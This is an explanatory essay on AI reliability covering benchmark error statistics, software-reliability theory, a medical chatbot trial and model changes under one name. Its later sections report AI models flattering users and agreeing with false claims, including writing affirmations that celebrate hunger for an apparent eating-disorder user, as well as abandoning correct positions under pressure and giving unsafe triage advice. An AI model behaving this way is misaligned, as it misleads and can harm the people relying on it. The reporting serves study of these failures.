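Visual errors are common both because 58% of the questions include an image and because images are harder than text for these models. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83–97% on text and 64–89% on images. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Longer reasoning can correct a slip in a procedure, but it probably can't recover a detail the model misread in the image.

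In 8% of wrong text answers, the model missed a detail that the question writer had changed, and solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a future model makes no errors in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three says how far. A model with failure rate p gets n independent questions right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

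(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,400. With six attempts at one question and no failures, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for that question. Repeated attempts at a question tend to succeed or fail together, so for a perfect score on Humanity's First Exam, it is safer to count the 544 questions than all 3,264 attempts. This would give an upper bound of 0.55% instead of 0.09%. The rule also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, so testers can't pool results from a model like Cursor's Composer across its updates.

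For now, the best models fail far too often on these questions for the rule to matter. At GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2%, a test of 100 random questions from the benchmark would have about a 90% chance of finding an error. On more ordinary questions, the rate could be low enough for a 30,000-question test to make sense. Running the model that many times is easy, but someone also has to collect representative questions and establish the right answers. At one minute per question, a person would need 500 hours to answer them all.

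Marking errors are another problem. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. Errors on that scale would hardly affect a comparison between models with error rates of several percent, but 0.3% is 30 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the tester is trying to demonstrate.

### Software that must be too reliable to test

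Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago with much stricter targets. Some aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this demand isn't absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

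Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to failure is ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help much. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

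Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester should give the system even odds of running another 1,000 without one. Stronger confidence would require other evidence, such as the record of the development method, but that is usually limited too. If a method has succeeded on all ten projects so far, the same approach puts its chance of succeeding on the next at 11/12, or about 92%.

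These arguments treat the program as a black box, so they also apply to neural networks. Engineers still test programs despite these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini said that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program judging the results could be trusted. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software. The reliability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and a chatbot that needs to be right 99.9% of the time is a much easier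 case than an aircraft.

### Asking less of the model

Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that a software failure does less harm. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that the probability of safety-critical software failing when needed was lower than 1 in 10,000. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

For an AI model, the separate mechanism could be a check on its answers. The chance that a wrong answer gets through is

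P(model is wrong) × P(check misses the error, given that the model is wrong)

If the model errs on 1 question in 100 and the check misses 1 in 100 of those errors, a wrong answer gets through once in 10,000 questions. Testing the check on 300 of the model's real errors would take about 30,000 questions, even though the model's own error rate can be shown with about 300 questions answered without a mistake. Planting errors is quicker, though it assumes that the check catches real errors as often as planted ones. Butler and Finelli describe the same difficulty for backup systems. Without an assumption about how failures coincide, engineers have to measure directly how often they do, which again takes a long test.

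Formal checks can avoid much of this testing, because a program verifies each output. A model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language can fail many times, since a proof checker rejects the invalid attempts. The checker could still have an error, or the formal statement might not express what people meant. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about proofs that software is correct, which apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, not to the real world. Formal checks don't help much with the visual errors that dominate this benchmark. A program can easily check whether a reply has exactly ten words, but to check a count of steaming mugs it needs a reliable way to count them.

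In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood study another way to avoid measuring joint failures. Their design has two channels, one with a very low failure rate and one that may have no faults. Suppose either channel alone can keep the system safe, the first fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the second has a 1% chance of containing any fault. If the first channel's failure rate doesn't depend on whether the second has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This works best when the second channel is simple enough for engineers to justify the 1% figure, which would be hard for another large language model.

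Stress tests are designed to find failures under harsher conditions than normal use. A mechanical part that survives an excessive load should survive a normal one, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually lacks this continuity and can fail on an ordinary combination of inputs. Humanity's First Exam is similar to a stress test. It is good at finding weaknesses, but we can't turn its results into an everyday failure rate without knowing how often people ask questions like these. If 1% of everyday questions were this hard and GPT-6.2 Astra got all the others right, it would fail about once in 4,500 questions.

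### When several models fail on the same question

A user could also ask three models and take the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³

With p at 3%, this is about 0.26%, an elevenfold improvement. But the errors in Humanity's First Exam are not independent between models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures received 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family.

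Littlewood and Strigini explain how programs can fail together even when separate teams build them independently: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a typical model fails a given question. The chance that two such models both fail a random question is the average of θ², which equals

(average θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying two models' error rates gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. If two models always fail the same 2% of questions and never fail the rest, both fail on 2% of questions, not the 0.04% that independence predicts. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Language models may have even more in common, because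 developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on each other's outputs.

Using several models still has some value. Two models that fail the same question may give different wrong answers, and the user can take the disagreement as a warning. The user gets no such warning when the wrong answers match. This could easily happen with counting, since more than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element.

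Human reviewers may complement a model better, because they find different questions hard. Across 19 skills, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did best on visual questions, where models did worst. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those only three solved. But the people in this study worked out their own answers. A reviewer who sees the model's count first may accept it, and one who recounts the mugs saves little time by using the model.

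## A trial of chatbots giving medical advice to the public

When someone asks a chatbot about a sudden headache, the outcome depends on what they decide to do next. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured such decisions in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine being the patient in a written scenario.

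Three doctors drafted ten scenarios about common conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as a right answer, and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

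Three groups consulted a language model. One used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searched the web before replying. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The models did not learn from the participants.

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario with no user involved. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but no group of people using them did so in more than 34.5%. The control group did better than the chatbot users, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

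The gap between the models and the participants was much smaller for the level of care. The models on their own chose the correct level in 56.3% of cases. About 43% of participants did so, with no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

None of the participants was ill, and each received £2.25. Real patients might try harder, but they might also be frightened, and they would have no written summary of their symptoms to copy from.

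### Where the accuracy was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's final answer.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
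| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the share of cases in which a model named a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points when a person described the symptoms. The share in which the person's final answer named one was at least another 34 points lower. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Its lead in conversation could be due to chance, since the margins of error there are about 6 points.

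Part of the first loss came from information that users left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who did not mention how severe the pain was, where it was or how often it came. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, also found that users often omitted context or asked leading questions.

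The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised a participant in Britain to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came from how users chose among the suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Most conversations contained a relevant condition, but users had little basis for telling relevant conditions from the others.

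### Exam questions and simulated users

Developers often cite scores on medical exam questions as evidence that a model is ready for patients. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition from their scenarios. For each condition, they compared a model's exam score with the scores of people who had used that model on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in some cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

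Noise may partly explain the missing correlation, since only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. But exam questions also leave out both steps at which the trial lost accuracy, because they supply a complete description of the patient and nobody has to act on the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues similarly that most tests begin after someone has put the patient's problem into words, which doctors do by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

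Simulated patients did not reproduce the human results, although they seem closer to real use. The Oxford researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models, with instructions to use lay language and no medical knowledge. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their choices of care also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, whereas people given the same combination often disagreed.

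The simulation was not much better at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing the level of care, each extra point of simulated accuracy on a scenario went with only 0.20 to 0.33 of a point of human accuracy on average, depending on the model, whereas a perfect match would have been one point. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human accuracy.

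These results cover one simulator with one prompt, and a better one might come closer. Developers still test chatbots on simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes triage chatbots that researchers improved this way, raising accuracy across 43 Indian scenarios from 86% to 92%. In one test, a simulated woman who was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding gave six reasons to put off seeking care, and the revised chatbot kept telling her to go. This is a cheap way to find and fix faults, but the Oxford trial gives reason to expect accuracy below 92% with real patients.

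### How people read a model's confidence

One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's confidence from its wording alone. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

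The models' own probabilities were higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59–60% of the time, where 50% is chance. On the multiple-choice questions, these people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest gave only one of these phrases and the answer, in about nine words, while the longest ran to about 115. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with the long versions, compared with 57% with the shortest.

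Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A patient who reads "I am not sure" can at least call a doctor, so honest wording may be more useful in medicine than it was in this experiment. The filtering was also done on finished responses, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its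 confidence.

Experience with chatbots may not help people spot errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more or considered themselves more familiar with them were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

### What newer models might change

The models in the Oxford trial were already old when the results came out in February 2026. No repeat with models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. However, the website Syfrah reproduces the registration of a randomised trial that compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine for self-diagnosis. One of the Oxford researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

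Some of the recent evidence comes from tests without human users, which don't measure what people do with the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of emergencies, the product advised patients to seek an evaluation within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department, though it recognised classic emergencies such as strokes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's exam-like prompts contributed to the failures. It compared exam-style prompts with messages written as a patient might write them, on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

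In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of users' final answers included one. Users therefore accepted a relevant suggestion at most about half the time. As a rough estimate, if a better model named a relevant condition in every conversation and users kept choosing as before, at most about 50% of them would give a right answer, barely more than the 47% in the control group. A newer model might also explain its suggestions more clearly, and users would then accept them more often. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Star, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as an earlier version did, which could help it name a relevant condition more often.

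The same three models, on the same ten scenarios, scored about 95% at naming conditions with no user, 61% with GPT-4o as the user and at most 34.5% with members of the public. Only the last figure measures usability for the public, because ISO defines usability in terms of specified users pursuing specified goals. Even that figure covers only naming conditions, where people using the models did worse than the control group. They did about as well as the control group at choosing care. A health service that wants to know whether a chatbot will help its patients needs to test the version they will use, with people like them, on the decisions they will face.

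### Studies in which assisted users did better

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found a clear benefit from a symptom-checking app, Ada, but not from ChatGPT. They gave 600 people in Germany case descriptions written by real patients and asked whether each patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. Participants answered before and after seeing advice. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's results and stayed about the same with ChatGPT, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

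The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out. Ada alone was right on 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and its users came fairly close to that. But the ChatGPT group did not improve, even though its symptoms were entered the same way, so complete information was not enough. In interviews for the same study, people liked the numbers Ada gave with its suggestions, such as how many people in 100 with those symptoms had a condition, and noticed that ChatGPT gave none.

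The two tools also had opposite effects on cases that needed only self-care. Ada raised the share of right answers in these cases from 13.1% to 36.9%, which accounted for most of its overall gain. ChatGPT lowered the share from 16.3% to 8.1% because it more often persuaded people to seek care. ChatGPT's users recognised more emergencies after reading its advice, 90.9% against 68.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A tool that sends too many people to a doctor could still be safer if it also catches more emergencies.

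Language models can help experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians made better decisions on questions about skin conditions when they used a language model. But they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have, even though they had their own medical knowledge and could read passages from the model's sources. The researchers had not warned them that some of its answers and citations were wrong. Experts don't always gain much, either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

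The largest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), varied how the chatbot ran the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information about the symptoms, and their diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate. Participants described their own symptoms, and the researchers compared the chatbot's list of up to five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. Only 1,228 participants reported one.

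This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover information that users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion, so they did not measure the second loss in the Oxford trial. Questions from a chatbot might make that loss worse. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking its answers and more often accepted wrong ones unchanged.

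## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and earlier changes under one name

A test of a chatbot applies to the version the testers used, and the company can replace that version without changing the chatbot's name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Each version had fixed weights, so neither learned during the test. Outsiders did not know what OpenAI had changed between them.

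The study's first version tested GPT-4 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The model's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that calls every number prime scores 100% and one that calls every number composite scores zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but they found no evidence that it had lost an ability.

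Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from their breakdown of the answers.

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version looks better than a guesser here, but these composites were easier. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. The revised result is therefore consistent with the March version mostly guessing on the hard cases.

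### What survives the criticism

The June version had stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, usually just a yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this.

It mattered more on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, the two versions scored 27.0% and 32.0%, so the June version was no worse at answering directly but had lost most of the benefit of the instruction.

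On 50 programming problems, the share of unedited answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's answers passed, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The newer version wrote better code, but it would still have broken any product that ran its output directly.

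Random sampling can't explain changes of this size. On opinion-survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that the regular fine-tuning afterward mainly changes its behavior. They agree that these changes can break products. If a customer's prompts have stopped working, it helps little to know that the model could still do the task with a different prompt.

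### How user feedback entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

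OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an update. OpenAI tests many small changes to post-training separately, combines the promising ones into one model and evaluates the result. During reinforcement learning, it scores replies using a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was the slow form of continued learning, because the weights stayed fixed after release.

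OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to the signals, but a simple case shows how harmless-looking changes can combine badly. Suppose that

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

An honest reply might have a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs score has weight w and the main score has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by 0.2 − 0.5w. If one change raises w from zero to 0.25, the honest reply still leads by 0.075. If a second change raises w to 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and reinforcement learning starts to favour flattery. Testing either change alone would have shown the honest reply ahead.

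### Why users approved of a more flattering model

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply when they first read it, usually before they act on it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests need no correction, and that a warmer tone raises approval on those from 80% to 85%. In the other ten, the user is wrong, and approval is 50% if the model honestly corrects them and 70% if it agrees. Switching to warmth and agreement raises average approval from 77% to 83.5%, but 2 points of that 6.5-point rise come from misleading the one user in ten who is wrong.

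Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how well approval tracks accuracy. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had standing instructions to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to flatter the user to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

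About 400 people then each used one of these versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and the flattering versions about the same as the ordinary one. They had little chance to catch factual errors because they were discussing topics such as a four-day working week. The experiment is better evidence that users don't penalise flattery than that more flattery always raises ratings.

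Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in Science in which Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 people. Those who talked with a flattering AI became more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted it more and wanted to use it again. A company that compared flattering and non-flattering models by repeat use would have picked the flattering one.

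### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

Public votes show a modest preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, people preferred the more agreeable reply 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The gap grew from 8.6 points to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, the gap on such claims was −2.3 points, meaning they chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often, so the preference depends on whom developers ask and how. Votes from ChatGPT's feedback buttons probably resemble those on the public site more closely.

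Training can enlarge a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge whose scoring rules rewarded values such as supportiveness. Under one set of rules, the judge was to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They compared each model with one trained on the opposite value, and the average gap in unwarranted agreement grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, so rules based on other values might have a smaller effect.

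Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that models learn most of their flattery before preference training. They tested checkpoints of three small open models after each training stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the flattery score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

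This weakens the claim that flattery comes from user feedback. It is less relevant to the April update, because Yang and colleagues studied fixed preference datasets, not signals from a live product, and OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o flattered more than the last. A model can get most of its flattery from earlier training and still flatter more when thumbs-up counts enter the reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

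### The test that was missing

Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and patterns of use with those of other users. The test group seemed to like the new version.

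Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over these impressions.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have estimated user approval more precisely, and approval had risen. Perez and colleagues had published a test in 2023 of whether models echo their users' opinions, and OpenAI had its own research on related problems, but neither was part of the release process. A model can pass every test a company runs and still have become worse in a way that none of them measures.

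Users noticed within days. OpenAI spent the weekend of 26 and 27 April watching early use, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected a smaller problem faster in June because it was already counting content flags and didn't have to rely on people's impressions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automatic monitoring had found an increase in replies that triggered content flags.

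Flattery is harder to count, because agreement is often correct. A test that counted all agreement as flattery would give better scores to models that contradict users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label each claim as valid or invalid before they mark the reply, and count only agreement with claims that need correcting.

OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Its first statement had promised users more control through personalisation, but this could work against the other remedies if it relies on stored information about the user.

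### Flattery in newer models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded the replies. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on a combined measure of flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. The graders agreed only moderately with each other, but the main results held with either grader's scores.

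The industry-wide trend is less encouraging. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that when Queen and Zou repeated old experiments on 20 models, three effects had grown stronger, including flattery. One company can improve between two versions while the trend across many developers worsens, and the two studies also used different prompts.

Models now differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts written to tempt them into unwarranted agreement, and the models gave in at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. These prompts are much harder than ordinary chat, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. *SPINE*, a 2026 benchmark of sustained pressure, measures how often a model abandons a correct position it has already taken. It reports that every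 model did so more often as the conversation went on, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 holding out best among the commercial models.

Memory can increase flattery with no change to the weights, so a test on a fresh account will miss this effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Those profiles were synthetic, but MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of people's real conversations, where a stored profile also had the largest effect. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

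### Changes under one name since then

OpenAI now announces many of its updates. Its release notes list new versions of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, each under the model's existing name. Each entry describes the change in a few sentences about style or quality. None of the three includes known limitations, which OpenAI had promised to disclose, though a June 2025 entry on voice mode does.

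Some changes become known later. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at two of its settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended. OpenAI recorded this in the notes under 4 February, the day it restored Extended. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than OpenAI intended, and anyone who benchmarked the setting during that time measured the reduced version.

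Outside researchers face the same problem. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) lists unannounced changes to models and their settings among the limitations of its results. Kirgis and colleagues tested one model name on OpenAI's developer interface twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. They also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through that interface as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered the developer version for evaluating what ChatGPT users get. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to grade, among other things, how much companies disclose about such changes.

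### The case for frequent updates, and for pinning

A model that never changes keeps its faults. Between March and June 2023, the share of harmful questions that GPT-4 answered when given a well-known trick prompt fell from 78% to 31%. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise users in distress more reliably. Because OpenAI could swap models under the same name, it was also able to remove the flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone's account in about a day. If users had needed to switch versions themselves, many would have kept it.

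Software developers can often choose between the two arrangements. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer both moving aliases, which the company can point at a newer model, and pinned versions, which keep the same model until the company withdraws it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) notes that the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant reached developers through the alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Both names that Kirgis and colleagues tested also ended in "latest", so their users had in effect accepted that a change could be reversed within two months.

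Providers can withdraw models quickly. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists shutdowns of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 within two weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants a month after the researchers measured them, so nobody can repeat the study through that provider. One of the four, Gemma 3 12B, has public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run it. A downloaded copy is the most durable form of pinning, though its settings may differ from the provider's.

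Members of the public have fewer options. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Even when a model is pinned, the filters, standing instructions and web search around it can change.

A business that pins a version can at least compare that version with its replacement before the deadline. *Low-Cost Assays* proposes doing this with fixed prompts and simple scoring rules, which are cheap enough to run on every release. It recommends adding new prompts each time, because developers may train later models on the published prompts.

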